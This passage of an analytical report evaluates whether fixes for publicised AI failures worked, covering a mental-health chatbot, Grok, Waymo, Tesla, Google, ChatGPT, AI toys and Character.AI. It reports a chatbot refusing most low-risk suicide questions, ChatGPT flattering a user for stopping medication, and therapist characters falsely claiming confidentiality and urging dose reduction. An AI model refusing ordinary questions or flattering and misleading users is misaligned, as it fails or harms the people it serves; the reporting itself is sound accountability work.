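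Ash did well on the artificial tests, but it also avoided answering many low-risk questions. On a set of 30 questions about suicide, it gave direct answers to only 5% of those that clinicians considered least risky, such as how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. The three GPT models answered all of these. In the next group, which included a question about how to help a suicidal friend, Ash answered 27% directly. A specialised service may have good reasons to steer such users towards a conversation about how they feel, but a general chatbot that did the same would leave many people without information they needed. The study's summary counts direct answers to these questions together with harmful answers, which makes the GPT models look more dangerous than they were.

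Real users can also be harder to protect than invented ones. One person had agreed with Ash on a private code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts or scars and colours for the degree of danger. When the person later used only the symbols, the safety filter did not flag them, but Ash's model recognised the code and offered crisis resources. A campaign group could add a case like this to its next multi-turn test, but only if it knew that people talk to chatbots this way. Companies can find such cases in their users' conversations, and OpenAI has far more of these conversations than Slingshot AI.

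## Failures counted in use after a fix was announced

When a failure happens to a real user, the company can't object that it came from a campaign group's unrealistic questions, but outsiders seldom see enough of these failures to count them. In two cases, though, outsiders could check what happened after a company announced a fix. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted its images publicly on the social network X, and cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, filmed Waymo's driverless taxis.

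### Grok's images on X

The Independent reported that on 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that let users alter photos of real people with Grok, for instance to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. Early reports gave only a rough idea of the scale. Reuters found at least 21 cases in which Grok fully complied with public requests of this kind (Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*). *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites another analysis that put the output at up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour on one day in late December.

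The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports a broader estimate by CCDH. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced in 11 days, and used AI to help sort them. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which would mean about 3 million in the full set.

With a sample this large, chance could shift the total by only about 30,000 images either way. How one defines and recognises a sexualised image affects the total far more. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. CCDH also counted images of men and children. Its figure of 23,338 images of children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

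CCDH also didn't examine the original photos or the users' requests, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its figure of 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, not of victims, since some of the images may show adults who had asked for them.

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on using it to undress people in images on 14 January. It eventually said it was blocking altered images worldwide if they showed real people in revealing clothing. CCDH's report can't have prompted these restrictions, because it includes a check of which images were still online on 15 January. Public anger and government pressure are better explanations. The New York Times lists investigations in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States, and the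 OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026) mentions national bans, some of which governments lifted after X introduced safety measures.

Blocking new images does not remove those already posted. In the 15 January check, people could still reach 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it.

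### The Reuters retest

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the restrictions with clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses and told it that those people had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results.

| Dates of the test | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
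|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January 2026 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 to 28 January 2026 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child, and it still produced two more images of him.

The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The Independent reported that Reuters couldn't tell whether the model, the company's policy or luck was responsible. Grok's reply described the request as inappropriate in only seven of the 24 cases where the reporters didn't get what they asked for. In others, Grok gave an error message, no answer or a picture of somebody else, so some of these may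 have been technical faults rather than refusals.

The second round is still important because xAI could have argued that the restrictions weren't fully in place during the first, which began on the day X added them. By the second, the restrictions were two weeks old, and the reporters had asked xAI for comment five days earlier. The company didn't answer their detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

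Grok's public account on X was producing fewer sexualised images, but the private chatbot still made them. X seems to have fixed the failure only where everyone could see it. This did some good, because a public image humiliates its subject before a large audience, and the public feature had made abuse very easy. But users could still make images in private and post them anywhere. Reuters gave no results for the private chatbot from before 14 January, so it may have been even worse earlier.

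ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request, so refusing was possible, as Claude's refusals had shown for questions about planned violence. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which some laws on such images specifically cover, so xAI could argue that its legal position differed from its critics' moral one. But that wouldn't explain why X had promised to block images of people in revealing clothing.

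In February 2026 Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, was still investigating X, and the European Commission had opened its own investigation on 26 January. A regulator could measure how far the public output had fallen by sampling another 20,000 images and sorting them as CCDH did, but only xAI could make the same count for private chats.

### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In September 2025, someone in Atlanta filmed one driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The video went viral, and in October NHTSA, the federal car safety agency, opened an investigation. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

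The Atlanta case led the Austin Independent School District to search video from its own buses, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers hadn't reported any problem with Waymo. In Texas, a driver who meets a bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm must stop and stay stopped.

The district is a public body, not a campaign group. It uses the cameras to fine anyone who passes a stopped bus illegally, and nobody staged the situations they recorded. But the district did use the videos to press Waymo for something it wanted.

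The following dates come mainly from the district's letters, federal records, NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

| Date | Event | Austin cases so far |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software that it later recalls | Not stated |
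| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation | Not stated |
| 29 October | The district asks Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in fines | 12 |
| 5 November | Waymo writes that it has updated its software | 14 |
| 14 November | A car stops for a student, then drives on while the student is still in the road | 19 |
| 17 November | The update reaches Waymo's whole fleet | 19 |
| 20 November | The district asks Waymo not to drive when children are getting on and off buses | 19 |
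| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles | At least 19 |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Cars pass two more buses | 24 by mid-January |
| 10 February | End of the period covered by a commentator's count | 25 |
| 25 March | A car passes a bus that is picking up children | At least 26 |
| 6 November | NHTSA begins to examine whether the recall fixed the problem | Not stated |

In its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 cases had occurred after Waymo's reassurance of 5 November, and concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". This conclusion was premature. Waymo installed the update over several days and finished three days after the last of the five cases, so some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. But Waymo contributed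 to the misunderstanding by announcing the update before every car had it.

Later violations gave the district a better argument. In early December, it lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed the tests. By 10 February, the total number of violations had risen by six since the update reached the whole fleet.

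The update seems to have helped in Austin. Waymo's cars passed 19 buses in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year, about 1.5 a week. After 17 November they still passed six in roughly nine weeks of school (allowing three weeks for holidays), about 0.7 a week, though Waymo had promised to solve the problem. These numbers are so small that chance could explain the drop, but a growing fleet would have pushed the count up.

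### The remote worker who answered "No"

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation in January 2026. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident on 12 January in which a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

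Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

In that case the software had stopped the car correctly, and a remote worker then gave it wrong information. The driving software might have passed a retest on its own. To fix the whole service, Waymo would also have to examine what its remote workers can see, how long they have to answer, and whether the car should send them a query at all when it has detected flashing lights.

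The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far, because the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. Human error also explains only this case. The board was still investigating the others, and it added the 25 March case to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

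### Whether the recall worked

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query about the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it had found happened after Waymo completed the fix. This is the strongest official evidence against the fix, but opening a query does not mean the agency has concluded that the fix failed.

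NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it counted came after the fix is hard to reconcile with the published counts. Austin recorded 19 cases before the fleet had the update and at least seven afterwards. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more, but even if all six came after the update, the total would be 19 before and 13 after. Either NHTSA knows of many unpublished cases, or it left out some of the early Austin ones. It has kept its totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The period after the fix was also much longer, so most incidents could fall in it even if they had become less frequent.

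Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that record is complete, it is good evidence that the company eventually fixed most of the problem. At the winter rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 14 more cases in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the start of April and early November. But a citation requires a camera on the bus and an official who reviews the video, and many school districts may have neither. NHTSA could resolve this uncertainty by publishing monthly incident counts.

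### Rates per mile and per bus

Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, and did so more safely than human drivers (Education Week, 2026). The district's counts offer some support for this, since only 25 of the about 8,000 illegal passes it recorded by all drivers between mid-August and 10 February involved Waymo.

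In School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, the commentator Jim Harris compared these violation counts with the number of vehicles in the Austin area, which had about 2.1 million vehicles and just over 100 Waymo cars. That works out to one violation for every 263 ordinary vehicles and one for every four Waymo cars, so Waymo's rate was about 65 times as high.

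This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a taxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. A rough per-mile estimate reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars drive two million miles a week, or about 650 miles each. If its 100 cars in Austin drove that much, they committed one violation about every 67,000 miles. If an ordinary car drives 250 miles a week, the other drivers committed one about every 1.7 million miles, which would make Waymo's rate 25 times theirs.

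Even that figure is probably too high. Many of the area's 2.1 million vehicles seldom go near one of the district's buses, while Waymo's cars stay in the city. If only a fifth of ordinary driving took place where it could meet such a bus, Waymo's rate would be only five times that of other drivers. The number of Waymo cars is also uncertain, and doubling it would halve Waymo's rate. The estimate casts doubt on the company's claim to have been better, but it can't establish how much worse Waymo was.

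The fairest measure would be violations per encounter with a bus that has its red lights on. Waymo's figure of "thousands" of encounters can't be used for this, because the company didn't say whether the figure included moving buses, and the published violations come mostly from one city. Waymo could give the number of encounters with stopped buses in Austin. The district could watch a sample of its videos and count the human drivers who stopped as well as those who didn't.

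Waymo also said its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than a human benchmark, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This figure doesn't measure how the cars behave around school buses. If it is right, though, it is a reasonable argument against taking the cars off the road at school times, since some passengers would travel with human drivers instead.

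### What the videos changed

The causes of the recall are better documented than the causes of the software update. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo's chronology begins with a case on 22 September that the company identified at least partly by monitoring its own cars. Waymo released the first updated software on 5 November, a week after the district's first letter. Writing and testing it would have taken longer than a week, so Waymo had probably begun work after the Atlanta video or the start of the federal investigation, though it might have begun without either.

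On 24 November, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo about the district's letter and its 19 documented cases (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The official asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at the times the district named and whether it had a suitable fix. By 5 December, Axios had reported that Waymo planned to file a recall (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The district's evidence had reached a regulator that could act on it, so it is very plausible that the videos contributed to the recall. They didn't persuade Waymo to suspend its service at school times, which was the district's main demand.

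The recall changed little in the cars because they already had the update, but it put on record what the fault was, which vehicles had it and when Waymo considered it fixed. A year later, NHTSA was able to ask whether those statements were true. Nobody has comparable powers to check a fix that a chatbot company announces in a blog post.

A similar fault has since appeared in how Waymo's cars respond to police. In late 2025 Austin police told Waymo that its cars sometimes disregarded officers' directions when the cars had a green light. Waymo said it had made progress on understanding gestures. A year later it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for faults that included failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). As with the buses, the car could stop correctly and then set off too early.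 The two faults may have different causes in the software, but Waymo's work on the bus fault evidently hadn't been enough to make the cars wait reliably for police officers.

### The Dawn Project's tests of Tesla's software

In June 2025, two months before the Austin school year began, the Dawn Project staged a demonstration in the city. The group, which campaigns against Tesla's driving software, parked a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop sign out. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) drove past the bus and hit a child-sized dummy in all eight runs.

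Eight failures in eight runs would be unlikely unless the software failed in that set-up at least two-thirds of the time, so Tesla couldn't plausibly blame a rare slip. But the runs don't show how often Teslas pass real buses, because the group chose where the bus stood and when the dummy appeared. Tesla also tells drivers to watch the road and take over when necessary, whereas Waymo's cars had no driver to do so.

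In August 2022, the Dawn Project had published video of an earlier test in which a Tesla repeatedly hit a child-sized mannequin on a track in California. Critics who examined the footage argued that the driving software wasn't switched on for at least part of it. The group released more footage and a sworn statement from the driver. Tesla sent the group a legal letter that called its claims defamatory and demanded that it take the videos down.

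The founder, Dan O'Dowd, also runs Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems for cars and other machines, so Tesla's supporters regard him as a competitor. His business and *Dateline*'s past use of hidden igniters are good reasons to check his results, but neither makes the results false. An independent tester could repeat the runs with the same software version and publish the car's records, which would show when the software was on and whether the driver touched the pedals.

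There seems to be no public evidence that Tesla changed its software because of either test. In February 2023, six months after the mannequin video, it recalled about 363,000 cars to update the software, but that recall dealt with junctions and speed limits rather than children in the road. The failures in June 2025 suggest that any work Tesla did after 2022 hadn't solved the problem, although the later test wasn't a strict repeat of the earlier one, because it added a school bus and used a much newer version of the software.

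The Dawn Project could make its work more useful by running the same test on every major release and on other companies' cars. A tester with a bus and a dummy can find out in an afternoon whether a new version still fails, while Austin's cameras can record a failure only when a robotaxi happens to meet a stopped bus.

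## Case reports of fixes, withdrawals and age limits

Austin's school district could count Waymo's violations because its buses had cameras. For most publicised AI failures, the only records are news stories, company statements and an occasional retest. Five of these cases have records detailed enough to follow over time. Users publicised failures in Google Photos, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT, while campaign groups demonstrated failures in Character.AI and a teddy bear called Kumma. All five cases were famous, so they can't show how often demonstrations work, but they allow a comparison of very different kinds of fix.

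### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Jacky Alciné, the programmer who found the "gorillas" label in Google Photos, posted the evidence on Twitter on 28 June 2015. A Google engineer, Yonatan Zunger, replied within hours. Google first tried to adjust the software and then removed the label. Zunger said the company was also working on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

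In January 2018 Wired tested Google Photos with about 40,000 pictures, many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. In May 2023 the New York Times tested the app with 44 pictures, and it still couldn't find a gorilla. Google has since added search based on its Gemini models, so the result may be different now.

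The fix would pass any retest because the app no longer has the gorilla label. It lasted through almost eight years of new versions, but these tests don't show that the software got better at recognising Black people, which was the underlying problem. The fix was also limited to one product. Wired found that the image service Google sold to other companies still used the label.

Google told the New York Times that the benefit of labelling apes didn't outweigh the risk of harm. This is a reasonable argument. Even if improved software made the mistake only once in 10 million photos of Black people, it would still label people as apes 100 times in a billion such photos. The only benefit would be that zoo visitors could find their pictures more easily. But without the label, outsiders lost the simplest way to check whether Google had made the longer-term fixes that Zunger mentioned.

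The New York Times found that Apple's photo app couldn't find gorillas either. Apple had had no similar scandal, so it may have copied Google's precaution. Facebook evidently hadn't done enough to prevent such mistakes. In 2021 its software showed people who had watched a video of Black men a prompt asking whether they wanted to see more videos about "Primates". Facebook apologised and switched off the feature.

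### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, X users shared Gemini pictures that showed German Second World War soldiers and the founders of the United States as people of various races. Google had launched the image feature three weeks earlier. On 22 February, within days of the first complaints, it stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure the next day. Google had adjusted the feature so that a request for a football player, for example, would produce people of different backgrounds, but hadn't allowed for requests where such variety was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. The failure thus came from a safeguard against image generators' tendency to show mostly white people.

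Google could probably have removed the adjustment within a day, but the older bias would have come back. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at first that he hoped to restore the feature within weeks, but it took six months. In late August 2024, Google began offering pictures of people again to paying subscribers, using a new image model called Imagen 3. This version blocked requests for realistic pictures of identifiable people or of children.

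The pause stopped all pictures of people, including harmless ones. To judge the rebuilt feature, a tester would need two sets of requests. One set would leave the person's background open, such as "a doctor", and the other would specify it, such as "a German soldier in 1943". If the tester used only the first set, a company could get a perfect score by always varying people's backgrounds, and if the tester used only the second, it could do so by never varying them.

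Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch procedures and more thorough testing. When the feature returned, Google said it had improved its sets of test questions. Outsiders can't easily check how much these tests influence later launches.

A later Google model had the opposite problem to the 2024 failure. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that Nano Banana Pro, when asked dozens of times for a picture of a volunteer helping children in Africa, almost always showed a white woman surrounded by Black children. Results from one prompt can't measure a model's general bias, but they suggest that Google still hadn't found a reliable way to decide when a picture should depart from stereotypes.

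Meta is a rough comparison. About a week after Google's pause, Axios found that Meta's image generator made similar historical mistakes. A week is too short to rebuild such a feature, but Meta could have paused it, as Google did. Publicity about a competitor wasn't enough to make Meta pause the feature that quickly.

### ChatGPT's flattery

The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic reached users by Friday 25 April. They soon posted examples, including one in which the chatbot praised a person for stopping their medication. OpenAI began rolling back the update the following Monday. It later explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened other signals that limited flattery. People had also liked the new version in small trials before launch, and OpenAI had trusted those results more than the doubts of its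 expert testers.

OpenAI kept its promise to test for flattery. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published scores from a new test, with higher scores meaning more flattery. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (64% lower), and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040. OpenAI also found that in early real use, flattery fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users compared with the latest GPT-4o.

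OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update by the time of the comparison with the latest GPT-4o, so the improvement was more than a return to normal. The fall measured in real conversations also makes it less likely that OpenAI had merely trained the model to do well on its own test. But OpenAI designed both measurements, and outsiders can't repeat the one that used real conversations.

Independent researchers have found that sycophancy remains common. In October 2025, the BrokenMath benchmark tested whether models would try to prove theorems that had been slightly altered to make them false. GPT-5 did best of the models tested, but it still accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Accepting a false theorem is a different problem from praising a user's bad idea, so this rate can't be compared with the one from OpenAI's test. But it shows that a model with a low score on OpenAI's test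 may still agree too readily in other ways.

Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University studied flattery closer to the kind that users had complained about. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more, so removing flattery may make a company's product less popular.

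Within days of GPT-5's release, many users complained that the new model was cold and asked for GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored the old model for paying users and made GPT-5 warmer, saying that its tests showed no increase in flattery. It didn't retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. Users had helped get the April update withdrawn, but some of them then pressed OpenAI to keep a model that was more flattering than its replacement.

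OpenAI's other promise, to let behaviour problems block a launch, is harder to check. There seems to be no public case of a flattery score delaying a release. Every new model may have passed, OpenAI may have fixed problems quietly before launch, or the rule may have little force. The company could remove most of the doubt by publishing the pass mark in advance.

### Kumma, the AI teddy bear

The US Public Interest Research Group's education fund (PIRG) found the failures in Kumma in a planned test. In November 2025 it included toys with AI chatbots in its annual survey of toy hazards for the first time. That survey, *TOYLAND REPORT 2025* (2025), gave them a 25-page chapter, alongside more traditional subjects such as toxic materials and button batteries.

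PIRG tested three AI toys, and Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, did worst. Landymore reports in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught Telling Kids* that the owner could choose between AI models. With one from the French company Mistral, the bear said where to find knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light a match. With GPT-4o, the default, it discussed sexual fetishes in detail after persistent but simple prompting. The safeguards worked at first but failed as the conversation went on.

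Kumma failed with models from two suppliers, so FoloToy couldn't put all the blame on one of them. The bear needed its own safeguards, whichever model it used.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access a day after PIRG's report, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and its other AI toys and announced a safety audit of all its products. After what it called a full week of review and testing, it resumed sales with stronger content filters and new safety rules, which it had installed through its online system. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, thought a week was rather short but said it mattered more whether the toys now performed better.

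It isn't clear which model ran Kumma after the bear's return. KnowTechie's *OpenAI lets the problematic AI teddy bear back in* reported that Kumma would use two versions of GPT-5.1. Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows Over Which Chatbot* noted that GPT-5.1 was an option in Kumma's online portal, but that neither OpenAI nor FoloToy had confirmed that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. The portal option is weak evidence, since FoloToy could have listed a model it wasn't allowed to use.

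If FoloToy's filters fixed the toy, other toymakers could copy them, but if a newer model did, toys that still used GPT-4o would need the same upgrade.

Whatever FoloToy changed, the effect has lasted. PIRG, which had exposed Kumma's failure and had no reason to be lenient, retested the bear a month later, in December 2025, and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. In another round of PIRG tests, published in November 2026, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when the chats were long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

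PIRG's results are weaker evidence on whether fixes transfer to untested subjects, because the later tests covered much the same subjects as the original ones. They also don't show how often Kumma refuses harmless questions or what children hear from it at home. Nobody outside FoloToy can tell whether the company now tests every update before installing it.

Hinduja (2026), who studies how young people use technology, cites the case of Kumma in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* to argue against a ban on AI toys that California's legislature was then considering. Hinduja points out that a tester found the problem and the company fixed it within weeks without a ban. The later test supports this account of Kumma, but other toys failed the same test, so it doesn't support the broader claim that public testing makes AI toys safe.

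### Other AI toys

Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, a plastic rabbit marketed for children as young as three, is the most useful comparison with Kumma. After PIRG reported the toy's failures in December 2025, an Alilo spokesperson told NBC News that the company was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review". In the 2026 test, the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers. It also told researchers where they might find bleach, knives and plastic bags. Its safeguards, like Kumma's in 2025, became less reliable as the conversation continued.

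FoloToy and Alilo both received bad publicity and promised a review, but only FoloToy's toy improved. This may be because FoloToy lost access to OpenAI's models and stopped selling, while Alilo, as far as is publicly known, faced only damage to its reputation. FoloToy may also have had better engineers or more money. Two companies are too few to separate these explanations.

The GoLabs AI Panda failed in 2026 in almost the same way as Kumma had a year earlier. It gave researchers instructions for lighting a match and a ten-point list of places to look for knives. GoLabs could have tested those exact questions after reading any news story about Kumma, but the scandal had evidently not led the company to make even a narrow patch.

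In January, Common Sense Media (2026) found that all the AI toys it tested had some safeguards around sensitive topics, but 27% of their outputs were still unsuitable for children. As with other campaign tests, this figure doesn't measure how often the toys give unsuitable answers in ordinary use.

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy also did little about other toys. OpenAI said it monitored its customers and enforced its rules against endangering or sexualising minors (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*), but it had acted against FoloToy only after PIRG's report. In March 2026, PIRG identified more than 20 toys that ran on OpenAI's models (da Costa, *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*). Its researchers also built their own teddy bear chatbots in 15 minutes, and generally needed only an email address and a credit card to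 get developer access.

A supplier has some excuse, because it sees the text that passes through its service but not the toy or the child. It could still ask new customers whether they make products for children, and search online shops for toys that advertise its models. Cross said in 2025 that removing one product was "far from a systemic fix" (CNN, *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM*, 2025), and the later tests supported her view.

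By late 2026, campaigners had turned their attention to retailers. NBC News tested a plush cat called Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, which its maker advertised for "safe roleplay", and found that it described massacres and gang rape. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the cat from their online stores after NBC contacted them. Amazon didn't reply and kept selling it (Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves After It’s Caught*).

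On 23 November, more than 155 organisations and experts, including the child advocacy group Fairplay, asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. Many of the listings promoted the toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Amazon first responded that it required products to comply with the law.

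Nine days later, Fairplay announced that Amazon had removed most AI toys for children. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that eBay and other retailers hadn't yet done the same. Brands must now get Amazon's approval before they sell AI toys and meet additional safety and privacy requirements, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026).

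The campaign probably made a large difference here. Amazon had kept selling the plush cat after NBC's questions, but did much of what the letter asked soon after receiving it. Other pressures were also growing, however. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* notes that a California law would soon ban the sale of such toys for four years.

A retailer's withdrawal protects future customers from failures that no tester has found. This is valuable because toys can have problems that better filters for sexual content would not fix. In its 2026 test, PIRG found that Curio's Grok rocket and Ropet's robotic pet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on, and that the pet took photos unexpectedly, even in a mode that was supposed to prevent this.

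But Amazon's withdrawal doesn't help families who already own a toy, and the coalition had also asked for warnings and refunds. The withdrawal may also be unfair to careful manufacturers. Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands, including Curio and Miko, which had both described their safety measures to NPR a year earlier. Hinduja's objection to a legal ban applies here, because a company has less incentive to invest in safety if shops treat it like its careless competitors. Pre-approval could restore that incentive if Amazon published its requirements and checked new versions. Fairplay says it is still unclear how the process will work, and a few AI toys had already slipped through.

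### Character.AI and its young users

Character.AI lets anyone create a character for other people to talk to, and users had created about 18 million by 2025. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, adult researchers set up accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. They chose ten characters to suit each child's interests and talked to each character for 15 minutes. They then dropped the characters that gave only dull or repetitive answers and had conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with the remaining 26.

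The researchers recorded 669 harmful interactions in about 50 hours of conversation, or one every four and a half minutes. They counted each harmful reply once, however many sentences it contained.

| Type of harm | Harmful replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | 15% |
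| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% |

The total of 669 harmful replies is less informative than it looks, because the report's headline figure gives their rate over time, not their share of all replies. If the characters replied twice a minute, about 11% of 6,000 replies were harmful. If they replied four times a minute, the share was less than 6%. One long romantic conversation could also account for dozens of the harmful replies. The researchers may have raised the count by dropping dull characters, although a real child would probably drop them too.

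Character.AI could also object that its characters are fictional and that the researchers raised sensitive topics themselves in some conversations, though the characters raised them in others. All the accounts were registered to minors, and the researchers stated the child's age within the first five minutes. They published the full conversations, so readers can judge how much the researchers prompted the characters.

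The test is most useful as a check on Character.AI's earlier fixes. The company restricted sexual conversations with minors in October 2024, and that December it announced new safety features, including limits on what teenagers could write and how characters could reply. ParentsTogether Action's researchers recorded the 296 sexual or grooming replies after both changes. There is no similar count from before, so the safeguards may have reduced such conversations, but they did not stop them.

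The company removed individual characters in October 2025 after the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported several, including one modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had already had more than 3,000 conversations. Removing characters one at a time is a limited fix on a site with millions of them, particularly if new ones appear without review. When ParentsTogether Action's researchers published a character, it was available immediately.

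The company announced a much larger change in October 2025, about eight weeks after ParentsTogether Action published its report. It would end open-ended chat for under-18s in November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lowered that limit.

The lawsuits and regulators were probably more important than the report. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company cited questions from regulators, and describes several lawsuits and press investigations without mentioning the test. According to Bloomberg Government, people on opposite sides also gave the lawsuits much of the credit. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said he had never in 30 years of litigation seen a company take responsibility in this way. Kathleen Farley, of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, expected other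 companies to follow because of government investigations and the public outcry the lawsuits had caused.

Bergman has an interest in crediting lawsuits, and Bloomberg's reporter was writing mainly about litigation. Still, the size of the change fits their explanation. A company can answer a critical report with a new filter, but it has a stronger reason to give up a whole group of users if each of them might lead to a costly lawsuit. The report may have helped by showing that milder measures had failed, which would have made those measures harder to defend in court or to a regulator.

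Whether the age limit works depends on the age checks. In August 2025 Character.AI didn't verify anyone's age, so a child could open an adult account. When the company announced the limit, it promised a new system to estimate users' ages. In a good retest, testers would open accounts with false adult birthdates, then talk about school, parents and friends as a 13-year-old might. If the system treated them as adults, the 669 harmful replies would still be relevant to children who lie about their age.

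The age limit left adults with access to open-ended chat and wasn't designed to make the characters safer. In January 2026, PIRG and the Consumer Federation of America published tests of five Character.AI characters that presented themselves as therapists. The Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) reports that two of them eventually supported a user who wanted to come off antidepressants and wrote personal plans for reducing the dose. One encouraged the user to disregard a doctor's advice. All five wrongly said the conversation was confidential, although the company's terms allow it to collect chats and share data with others.

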